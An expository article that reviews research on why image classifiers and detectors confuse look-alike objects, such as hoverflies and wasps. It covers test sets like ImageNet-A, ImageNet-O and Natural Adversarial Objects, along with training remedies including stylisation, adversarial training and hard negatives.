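The simulation also provides little evidence about resemblance to another species, because its birds exaggerated their own size and copied nothing. Evolution also has no gradients to follow and can only keep variants that happen to do better. A bright pattern may attract predators, a risk the simulated birds did not face.

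The network that judged the birds never changed in response. Laan and de Polavieja defend using a fixed network when patterns evolve much faster than the receiver's perception, but this fits hoverflies and birds poorly. As harmless hoverflies become more common, a bird that tries a few banded insects has more reason to keep eating them. In the invented example, this shift in prior odds lowers the probability of "wasp" from 0.90 to 0.47. A classifier trained on equal numbers of wasps and hoverflies would keep giving every blurred, banded insect a 0.90 probability of being a wasp, even in a meadow where most of them were hoverflies, until somebody corrected its prior odds or retrained it.

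## Test sets of unaltered photographs that models get wrong

If classifiers confuse look-alikes because they rely on cues that usually work, such confusions should appear among their mistakes on ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A, one of two collections that Hendrycks and colleagues built in 2019, contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet categories that a widely used network misclassified. However, nobody chose the photographs for their resemblance to other categories, and researchers later attributed many of the errors to the background.

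### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The researchers downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on user-supplied labels. They then cut the collection down in three steps. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs.

Two ResNet-50 networks labelled ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. This removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs and left 8,925.

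Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 examples of each. That left 1,452 dragonfly photographs. They searched these by hand for clear images containing only one listed category and picked 80.

The second step makes the collection a poor guide to how often look-alikes cause errors. If the limit of 15 applied to each pairing of a true and a wrong label, the 1,452 dragonflies must have received at least 97 different wrong labels, and dragonflies do not resemble that many of the 200 classes. If the networks often mistook dragonflies for one other insect, this step would have removed most of those mistakes.

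The choice of categories had a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted every error to be egregious, like labelling a Persian cat "candle", so they avoided pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Some similar pairs remain, such as bee and fly, so a hoverfly that the networks labelled "bee" could have qualified.

### What a score near zero means

Even a good network scores zero on a test set made up only of images it got wrong. Scores on such a set are therefore informative only for networks that weren't used to select the images.

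Suppose two networks each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and someone builds a test set from the 100 that the first network gets wrong. The second network will get about 90 of those right if the two networks' errors are unrelated, and none if both fail on the same photographs.

Real networks are close to the second case. They normally label at least 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from these 200 categories correctly, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured these accuracies on ImageNet-A:

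| Network | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | convolutional | 2.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | convolutional | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | convolutional | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | vision transformer | 28.2% |

So the networks share weaknesses, but not necessarily 98% of their everyday errors. The filter kept only photographs that two networks misclassified on ten crops each, with little probability on the right label, and similar networks are likely to misclassify such extreme cases too.

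All of these networks were trained on ImageNet, which may be why they fail on the same photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much different models' accuracy in each category depends on cues that merely tend to accompany the object. Across pairs of models, the per-category results had an average correlation of 0.69, so models tend to rely on such cues in the same categories.

These accuracies are out of date, and even in 2021 they were not the best available. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites 83.7% for a larger network trained on a lot of extra data. A collection filtered with ResNet-50 contains photographs that were difficult for networks of that generation, and later models may fail on quite different ones.

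### Objects outside the list

The second collection, ImageNet-O, holds 2,000 photographs of objects outside the standard ImageNet categories. A ResNet-50 labelled them with high confidence when its confidence should have been low. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the standard categories from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, then took the photographs from what remained and made the final selection by hand.

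The test mixes these photographs with ordinary pictures from 200 listed categories and ranks them all by how unfamiliar they are to the network, measured as the negative of its top softmax probability. With a good network, the unlisted objects rank at the top. At any cut-off in the ranking, precision is the share of pictures above it that are unlisted, and recall is the share of all unlisted pictures that lie above it. The AUPR score is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall.

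For example, if the only two unlisted objects among twelve pictures rank third and eighth, precision is 1/3 at third place and 2/8 at eighth, for an average of 29%. On the full test, random ranking scores 16.67%, which is the share of unlisted objects if they appear in 2,000 of 12,000 pictures. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so their confidence barely helped to identify unlisted objects.

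Like these objects, a look-alike missing from the list can only receive a wrong label. The peacock spider in the three-label example received 82% for "wasp" because it fitted the other labels even worse. ImageNet-O includes a similar case, *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which resembles the listed triceratops. But it also includes verdigris, the green film on old copper, which has a less clear resemblance to any listed object. Photographs were selected for ImageNet-O because they received high-confidence labels, and resemblance is only one possible reason for high confidence.

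### Background as a rival explanation

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of error but did not count how often each occurred. Some errors seem to come from resemblance. Networks confused digital clocks with calculators and keyboards, and mistook thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Other errors came from things that often appear together in photographs. Networks predicted "shovel" from snow, "nail" from wood, and "hummingbird" from a feeder.

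Li and colleagues suspected that the second kind of error was widespread. They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A were often small, surrounded by clutter or out of their usual setting, like a stingray on a shore. To check, they picked 100 of the photographs at random and made saliency maps for a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The network labelled only 6% correctly. In about 70% of its errors, the regions that most supported the wrong label did not overlap the object.

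This is the closest thing to a count of what causes errors on ImageNet-A. With only 94 errors, the sampling uncertainty is about nine percentage points either way, and the researchers judged the overlap by eye from fairly coarse maps. Still, if an error depends on something other than the dragonfly, the insect's appearance is very unlikely to have caused it.

An error can also involve both background and resemblance. The network labelled one of the photographs, of a lynx on a wooden bridge, "park bench" with 72.8% confidence. It had responded to the planks under the lynx, which look like a bench, rather than to the lynx itself.

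### Finding the object first

If backgrounds cause the errors, a system that finds the object before naming it should do better. Li and colleagues tested this with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. To get a single answer for the whole photograph, they kept the most confident box for each category and took the label with the highest score. For one photograph, the detector gave "ant" 0.13 and "breastplate" and "bison" 0.06 each, so the answer was "ant", which was correct.

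| Network | Alone | With detection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.9% | 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 53.95% |

AdvProp trains classifiers on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. The EfficientNet results are more convincing because the classifier did not change, whereas some of the gain for the first two networks could come from further training on about 88,500 pictures with bounding boxes. The researchers lacked the computing power to train a detector around EfficientNet, so a detector built on ResNeXt-101 proposed up to 20 regions and EfficientNet labelled each one.

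Next, ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects by hand. They also removed 127 photographs that showed objects from several categories or that they couldn't recognise even when they knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it. Another, labelled "cucumber", showed eyeshades that someone had apparently mistaken for cucumber slices, so a network would be marked correct only if it made the same mistake.

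Cropping to the boxes raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.2%, and that of the best EfficientNet from 44.7% to 59.6%. ResNet-50's gain is partly an artefact, because the collection contains only photographs it had misclassified, and almost any change to them would have produced some right answers. But a ResNeXt-50, which was not used to select the photographs, improved almost as much, from 4.8% to 29.4%.

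A cropped object also fills more of the picture, which makes its details easier to see. To separate this effect from that of removing the background, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed each group to ResNet-50 at roughly the object's original scale. Accuracy was then 16.9%, so about two-thirds of ResNet-50's gain came from removing the background and one-third from enlarging the object.

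ResNet-50 still misclassified about three-quarters of the cropped photographs, and the best EfficientNet misclassified 40%. Some of these errors must be due to the object's own appearance, and others to odd poses, poor light and any background left in the corners of the box.

### ImageNet-A-Plus and two volunteers

To study those remaining errors, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-A-Plus. They removed photographs in which the object was very small, then those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping. They cropped the remaining 3,286 so that each object filled about the usual share of the picture for its category, such as 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. The best EfficientNet was right on 49.6% of these pictures, compared with 35.5% of the uncropped versions.

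Four adults studied three example pictures for each of the 200 categories and took a qualifying test, which two failed. The other two labelled 600 pictures from ImageNet-A-Plus with accuracies of 79.5% and 76.7%. Both were right on 384 pictures, only one was right on 169, and neither was right on 47. At least one person therefore recognised the object in 92% of the pictures, so most of the pictures contained enough information to identify it.

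The comparison still favours people, because the researchers again chose pictures that a network had misclassified. But the volunteers had to remember 200 categories, and may have made some of their errors because they forgot one. The networks also did worse on the pictures that people found harder, which suggests that some of the difficulty is common to both.

The new collection does not isolate look-alikes either. With most of the background gone, ResNet-50 labelled some shoes "cowboy boot", an understandable confusion, but it also labelled a red fox "flamingo". Li and colleagues attribute that error to an unusual shape, though few people would think the fox looks like a flamingo.

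### Detectors that label a shark "airplane"

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied the same kind of selection to object detectors, which are a useful comparison because they are trained to locate objects as well as label them.

The researchers ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs. It had learned the 80 categories of MSCOCO, a standard collection for detectors. They looked for wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8, using this measure to decide whether a predicted box matched one that people had drawn:

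$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the boxes overlap}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

Two boxes of 100 units each that share 60 units have an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43, which is below the 0.5 needed for a match. A confident box counted as an error if it matched no object or matched one with a different label.

Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO) contains 7,934 photographs selected from 43,860 candidates. Five people checked each model error and decided by majority vote. They rejected blurred or partly hidden objects, badly placed boxes, and labels that turned out to be right. They also rejected drawings and pictures on billboards, which removed one kind of look-alike from the collection.

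Many of the published examples are clearly look-alikes. The detector labelled a shark "airplane", a coin "clock", a moth "umbrella" and a rhinoceros "elephant". Lau and colleagues report that in most of the errors, the object superficially resembles the category it was mistaken for, but they give no count and did not ask independent judges to assess the resemblance.

In all four examples, the object's real category is missing from MSCOCO's list. Unlike a closed-set classifier, a detector can leave an object without a box, so the missing category didn't force it to assign a wrong label. The table shows how much these unlisted objects affect scores, which are given as mean average precision (mAP): precision averaged over levels of recall and then over categories.

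| Detector | MSCOCO | NAO | NAO, ignoring boxes on unlisted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

Ignoring the unlisted objects restores 13 of the 39.8 points that EfficientDet-D7 lost, about a third, and all of the points that Faster R-CNN lost. EfficientDet-D7 also scores below the smaller EfficientDet-D4 on NAO but above it on MSCOCO, as one would expect if the selection lowered D7's score the most.

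Lau and colleagues also tested whether the background caused the errors. They used Mask R-CNN to cut out the object detected with the highest confidence in each picture and put it in front of six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and the sky. The detector's confidence changed little. When they swapped random patches within the predicted boxes, EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly, and it still labelled an underwater shark "airplane". They conclude that detectors depend too much on local texture and small parts, and too little on the surroundings.

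This seems to contradict Li and colleagues because the systems learned different things. An ImageNet classifier learns to associate a whole photograph, including the scenery, with one label. A detector also learns where the labeled object is, so it is less likely to name the bridge instead of the lynx, and a larger share of its errors should come from the objects themselves.

### The same animals on different backgrounds

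Backgrounds also affect the accuracy of models trained on images and text. Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal to measure this effect (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). They downloaded 300 to 800 recent iNaturalist photographs of each animal and removed those in which the animal was unclear or did not fill most of the picture. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and compared CLIP's accuracy across them. They kept animals for which accuracy varied by more than five percentage points, using photographs with the background where CLIP was most accurate as the easy group and those with the background where it was least accurate as the hard group. CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

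| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

These figures exaggerate the drop because they come from the CLIP model used for the selection. Across the whole collection, that model's accuracy was 30.2 percentage points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. The drops of 9.4 to 24.2 points in other CLIP models are better evidence of a shared weakness. Wang and colleagues also found smaller drops for networks trained on ImageNet, and describe those networks as more robust to these backgrounds. They may be, but a collection built from CLIP's failures puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

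The easy and hard photographs differ in more than background. A vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, and a vulture in a tree is probably perched with them folded. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gap between easy and hard photographs the background explains by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. The gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole picture plus a mask marking the animal, it shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2. Because more than half of the gap remained even with the cutouts, the researchers conclude that the hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than the background.

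*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) gives CLIP's accuracy on the two groups from different parts of each picture:

| Input | Usual background | Unusual background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole photograph | 83.5% | 68.0% | 15.5 |
| animal alone | 81.6% | 68.4% | 13.2 |
| background alone | 70.2% | 53.0% | 17.2 |

Removing the unusual backgrounds hardly changed the accuracy, so they can't have misled this model very often. The last row is surprising because it is hard to see how a model could name so many animals from the scenery alone. If the gap left by the animal kept its outline, the model might have used the outline.

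*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by showing the same animal in front of every background, including snow, forest and desert. It covers 33 categories, such as prairie chicken and barn spider. However, its photographs are altered.

### Which errors come from resemblance

A look-alike error has to meet two conditions. The wrong label must name something that the object resembles in people's eyes, and the object's own appearance must cause the error. By that standard, the examples divide as follows:

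| What the photograph shows | Wrong label | Look-alike error? |
|---|---|---|
| coin | clock | yes, both are round with characters near the rim |
| digital clock | calculator | yes |
| shark | airplane | yes, and it survived the swapping of patches |
| lynx on a wooden bridge | park bench | not for the lynx, though the bridge resembles a bench |
| snow | shovel | no, the two only occur together |
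| swimming alligator | fox squirrel | no |

Some errors need both a resemblance and a misleading background. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, and it correctly classified only about 42% of the spiders photographed against a beach. Guessing would have given 50%, so the beach apparently biased it towards "crab". The animals' similar arrangement of legs may also have contributed, since a beach alone might not make CLIP mistake a horse for a crab. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) deliberately combines resemblance and background by training classifiers on pairs of similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken. Each animal appears against only one background in training, and the backgrounds are swapped for the test. Failure on this test shows that a classifier relies on background, but the animals' similarity may have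 encouraged that reliance by leaving fewer other differences to learn.

*From What to How* (2025) sorted more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models by cause and found four recurring kinds: words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the picture, and misleading visual associations. Resemblance is not a separate category, but this does not show that it is rare. The study searched for model components that contributed unexpectedly to confident answers, and a component that responds to the bands on both wasps and hoverflies might not seem unexpected.

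None of these studies asked people to judge, for a random sample of errors, how much the object resembled the wrong label. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, but the judges would also need to rate each object against a randomly chosen wrong label, because people can find some likeness between almost any two things. The share of errors judged to involve a resemblance would still apply only to the collection studied. ImageNet-A, for example, includes at most 15 examples of each confusion, so a mistake that networks make thousands of times would count no more than one they make 15 times.

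## Training methods meant to reduce these errors

Classifiers learn to rely on texture, backgrounds or fragile patterns, so different training might teach them to use other cues. Some methods restyle the training images or train the network on images altered to fool it, and others add more images or harder ones. Researchers have mostly tested the resulting classifiers on noise, blur and deliberate attacks, so much of the evidence about natural look-alikes is indirect.

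### Stylised pictures

Geirhos and colleagues restyled every ImageNet picture to look like a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A restyled lemur roughly keeps its outline, but unrelated brushwork replaces its fur. To check that little useful texture remained, the researchers trained a BagNet with 9-pixel windows. Its top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary pictures but only 10.0% of stylised ones. A ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of a picture, reached 79.0% on the stylised ones.

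Training on stylised pictures alone produced the rise in shape bias from 22% to 81%, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds together raised accuracy to 74.6%, and a further round on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original 76.1%. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in networks that label every pixel of a scene, where the share of stylised segments controls the balance between shape bias and accuracy on the original images.

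Mixed training also cut the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on a standard test of pictures corrupted by 15 kinds of simulated noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to greater use of shape. But the mixture also doubled the number of training pictures and made them far more varied, which could have helped by itself.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks by attacking it throughout training. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the objective as

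$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, $y$ the correct label of picture $x$, and $\ell$ the loss. The inner part looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the training pictures. If the limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for each colour value, a value of 100 out of 255 can change to anything from 92 to 108, and the network should give the same label throughout.

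Nobody can exactly solve the inner problem, which is to find the change to a picture, within a set limit, that raises the loss most. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the picture back whenever a step exceeds the limit. Zhang and Zhu used 20 steps, and each step needs its own pass through the network, so training takes roughly 20 times as much computation as usual.

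They trained ResNet-18s in this way and tested them on stylised pictures. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so they added a control, an ordinary network that they left underfitted so that its accuracy was similarly low. These are some of the results for Caltech-256, a collection of 257 categories:

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | Stylised pictures |
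|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% |
| ordinary, underfitted | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| adversarial, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% |
| adversarial, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| adversarial, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% |

Every row uses an attack limit of 8/255, and the last column covers only pictures that the network labelled correctly before they were stylised. The control shows that lower accuracy alone does not make a network better at classifying stylised pictures. Shuffling square pieces of the pictures usually reduced the adversarially trained networks' accuracy more, which also suggests that they depended less on texture.

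Zhang and Zhu concluded that more robust networks are better at capturing shape. Their table only partly supports this. The network trained at 1/255 did best of these five on stylised pictures but had almost no defence against the attack, although it would have coped better with the weaker attacks it had trained on. Among the adversarially trained networks shown, the more robust ones did slightly worse on stylised pictures.

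In another test, which is more relevant to mimics, they filtered the pictures to keep only coarse structure or only fine detail. With coarse structure alone, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers, while the ordinary network kept 15.8%. With fine detail alone, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%. A hoverfly's misleading bands are coarse, and its antennae, which are the useful cue, are fine, so an adversarially trained network would probably detect the bands well and the antennae poorly.

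These networks may also learn something simpler than shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examined their individual units and found mostly detectors of low-level features, with no strong bias toward shape or texture. This is consistent with the anagram experiment by Doshi and colleagues, in which adversarial training barely improved the recognition of how parts fit together.

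### Whether shape bias causes the robustness

Zhang and Zhu changed a network's robustness and looked at which cues it then used. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, instead changed which cues a network used and measured its robustness to image corruption, not to adversarial attack.

They mainly used edge maps, black-and-white drawings of a photograph's contours that keep the shape and discard the texture. They also stylised the edge maps, which added variety without restoring the original texture. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet categories, first on one kind of altered picture and then on altered and ordinary pictures together. All the networks were about 87% accurate on ordinary photographs, so general accuracy cannot explain the differences in the table below. The table's middle columns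 count answers to 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from these counts.

| Training pictures | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
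| stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the shape matches, but accuracy on corrupted pictures fell by 2.7 percentage points. If shape bias caused the robustness, accuracy should have risen. Stylising the edge maps raised accuracy by 9.8 points. Blending photographs into them added another 7.2 points, although it cut the shape matches by more than half. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variety of style produces the robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

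The experiment's comparison between edge maps and stylised photographs is uneven. In the second stage of training, the researchers gave stylised photographs full weight but edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of photographs, because a higher weight reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. The comparison between plain and stylised edge maps is fair. Mummadi and colleagues also rank the networks by shape matches, which puts edge maps above stylised photographs, whereas the usual formula puts them below. Their conclusion holds under both measures, since the network that performed best on corrupted images had one of the lower shape biases on each.

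The two studies are compatible. Attacking a network during training can make it rely more on contours, but a network taught to use contours in other ways can still have no defense against noise. Neither study tested whether relying on shape helps with look-alikes.

One further result suggests that a large change in training may be unnecessary. Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained on photographs, froze its filters and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift their responses. After tuning on blurred pictures, its accuracy on blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Ordinary training had evidently produced useful features and given them little weight. (This is not a practical remedy, because the tuning used the same distortion as the test.)

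### ImageNet-A then and now

Hendrycks and colleagues tried many of these methods on ImageNet-A, their collection of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. They kept the architecture fixed and changed the training:

| Change to ResNet-50's training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| none | 2.17% |
| adversarial training | 1.68% |
| stylised pictures | 2.30% |
| AugMix (blends several distorted versions of a picture) | 3.8% |
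| Cutout (hides part of a picture) | 4.4% |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 7.3% |
| first training on photographs of scenes | 1.56% |
| first training on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million pictures | 11.41% |

The training methods that most changed the balance between shape and texture barely reduced these errors. Hiding or replacing parts of the training pictures helped a little more, perhaps because the most obvious part of an object is sometimes missing and the network has to learn others. Training on ten times as many labelled pictures helped most, but the network still misclassified almost nine in ten photographs.

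Recent results for ResNet-50 are hardly better. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes through all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs reached 76.7% on ordinary pictures and 2.5% on ImageNet-A. Models trained on captioned pictures from the web do far better. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) reports 47.8% on ImageNet-A for CLIP, and between 51.0% and 58.3% for five methods of adapting it. The same CLIP model scored 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet, ten points below that ResNet-50, so better general performance on ImageNet does not explain its advantage on ImageNet-A.

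It is hard to say how much of that advantage comes from the training data. CLIP also learns from captions, and the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Many came from Flickr and iNaturalist, so some may be in the web collections used to train models like CLIP.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) separate the effects of data and training method more clearly. They used the same 2.3 billion captioned pictures throughout while changing the training recipe step by step, and measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and average accuracy across six test sets, including ImageNet and ImageNet-A. Several changes raised the average two or three times as much as they raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Heavier cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images added 0.7 points to the average and 2.4 points on ObjectNet, a set of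 pictures of objects in unlikely situations. Training technique therefore still matters when data are plentiful, but the average cannot show whether look-alike errors became rarer.

### Why a pixel budget does not cover a mimic

Adversarial training aims to keep a classifier's labels correct on images that differ only slightly from its training photographs. Suppose a classifier measures only the contrast of an insect's bands, on a scale from 0 to 255. The plain flies in its training set score between 0 and 10, and the wasps between 90 and 110. With a budget of 8, meaning that scores can shift by up to 8 points, adversarial training teaches the classifier to label scores up to 18 as "fly" and scores from 82 to 118 as "wasp". A hoverfly that scores 95 falls well within the wasp range, so the objective rewards the classifier for calling it a wasp and for keeping that label if the contrast changes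 slightly.

A real photograph contains much more than band contrast, so a new photograph of a hoverfly will normally lie outside the budget around every training picture. A difference of more than 8 steps in a single colour value is enough to put it outside. The training objective then doesn't determine whether the network should label the photograph "wasp". The label depends on how the network generalizes, and a picture with a wasp's colours and bands may well be labelled a wasp.

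Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks on images outside the perturbation budget. They used an image generator to find pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers strongly disagreed, such as one that the first labelled "lion" and the second "race car". For each of 1,008 such pictures, ten people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the human choices, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

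The figures near 50% are less damning than they look, because the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. When two classifiers disagree and a person must pick one of their two labels, exactly one classifier matches the person's choice. One classifier could still have matched people's choices most of the time, with the others matching less often, but all four scored about the same.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training moved these classifiers closer to human judgement or further from it.

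Other work suggests that adversarial training can bring a network's judgements of similarity closer to people's. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially tuned versions of CLIP and DINO matched human judgements of visual similarity better than the originals. That would not necessarily help with mimics, because people also think hoverflies look like wasps, and a network that shares their sense of similarity would place the two close together.

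### Look-alikes as training examples

A more direct remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are examples that a model easily mistakes for another category, such as hoverflies that look like wasps. If a classifier gives a hoverfly a 0.90 probability of being a wasp, training pushes up the correct label's score with a strength of at least 0.90, compared with 0.01 for a plain fly that the classifier already labels correctly with a probability of 0.99. One hoverfly among 99 plain flies would therefore supply almost half of the total push, so learning to use the antennae to tell hoverflies from wasps would noticeably reduce the training loss.

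Models such as CLIP are trained on hard negatives only by chance, because training contrasts each picture only with captions in the same batch. A picture of a hoverfly helps the model learn to tell hoverflies from wasps only if the batch includes a caption about wasps. If one caption in 100,000 mentions a wasp (an invented figure), a batch of 32,768 contains at least one such caption 28% of the time, and a batch of 65,536 does 48% of the time. When Bolya and colleagues doubled their batch size from 32,768 to 65,536, scores rose by 0.6 points on ordinary ImageNet and by 1.1 points on the average of six test sets. They point to hard negatives as the reason, but the change also doubled the number of pictures seen in training, from 12 to 24 billion, and either could explain the gain.

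Training on difficult pictures does not always work. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the rest, and it was still right less than 2% of the time. But the network had only about 30 photographs per category, with a wide variety of wrong labels and misleading backgrounds. A few hundred labelled photographs of hoverflies would all train the network on the same distinction, so this result is weak evidence about whether training on them would work.

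Training against shortcuts may be an alternative when nobody has labelled the confusing cases. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) reports that, of the methods it compared, its retraining method had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-A and the smallest drop in accuracy from the validation images. The networks it tested had learned only the broad categories of ImageNet-9, which is easier than telling apart the 200 categories in ImageNet-A.

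Developers can also give look-alikes their own label. The peacock spider classifier had one and still often labelled some of the displays as insects. A separate label prevents the errors that occur when none of the available labels is correct, but the classifier's features must still distinguish the look-alike from what it resembles. A general label for "everything else" is harder to train because developers have to supply examples of it. Outlier Exposure, a method that uses such examples without adding a label, worked on the small pictures of Tiny ImageNet, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that its developers could not get it to work on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

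### Declining to answer

If a classifier can leave some pictures unlabelled, it should make fewer mistakes on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this by plotting accuracy against the response rate, the share of pictures that the classifier labels, starting with those it is most confident about. The classifier also loses any correct labels it would have given to the pictures it skips.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 insect photographs. It labels 500 with a confidence of 0.99 and gets five wrong. It labels 350 "wasp" with a confidence of 0.90, but 50 of these are hoverflies. The other 150 are poor photographs, which it labels with a confidence of 0.60, getting 60 wrong.

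| Minimum confidence | Pictures answered | Errors | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 115 | 88.5% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 55 | 93.5% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 99.0% |

At the first threshold, the classifier refuses 150 pictures and avoids 60 errors, or 2.5 refusals for each error avoided, but it still mislabels every hoverfly. At the second, it refuses another 350 pictures, made up of the 50 hoverflies and 300 real wasps, which is seven refusals for each additional error avoided. The second threshold is worthwhile only if a refusal, which might mean sending the picture to an expert, is less than a seventh as bad as a mistake.

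A better measure of unfamiliarity might flag the hoverflies but not the wasps. Hendrycks and colleagues tested three alternatives to the top softmax probability on ImageNet-O, their collection of objects outside the label list, where random ranking scores 16.67%. The first, the largest raw score, should in principle flag a picture that fits no label well, like the spider in the three-label example, but it only changed DenseNet-121's result from 16.1% to 15.8% and a ResNeXt-101's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Adding a branch trained to estimate confidence lowered the result to 14.3%, and training the network to recognise rotated pictures as well left ResNet-50 at 16.2%.

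Pretraining ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset raised its score on ImageNet-O from 16.2% to 21.9%. But the two datasets overlap, so the training data included some of the objects that were meant to be unfamiliar.

### Resolution and extra views

When a photograph does not show the antennae, a better picture is needed. Bolya and colleagues added a final stage of training at 336 pixels a side instead of 224, and kept total training computation the same by using smaller pictures earlier on. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ordinary ImageNet and by 1.4 on the average of six sets, the largest gain on that average among the steps for which they give figures. Antennae that cover 20 pixels at the lower resolution would cover 45 at the higher one. The model must also process 576 patches per picture instead of 256, so each answer takes more than twice as much computation.

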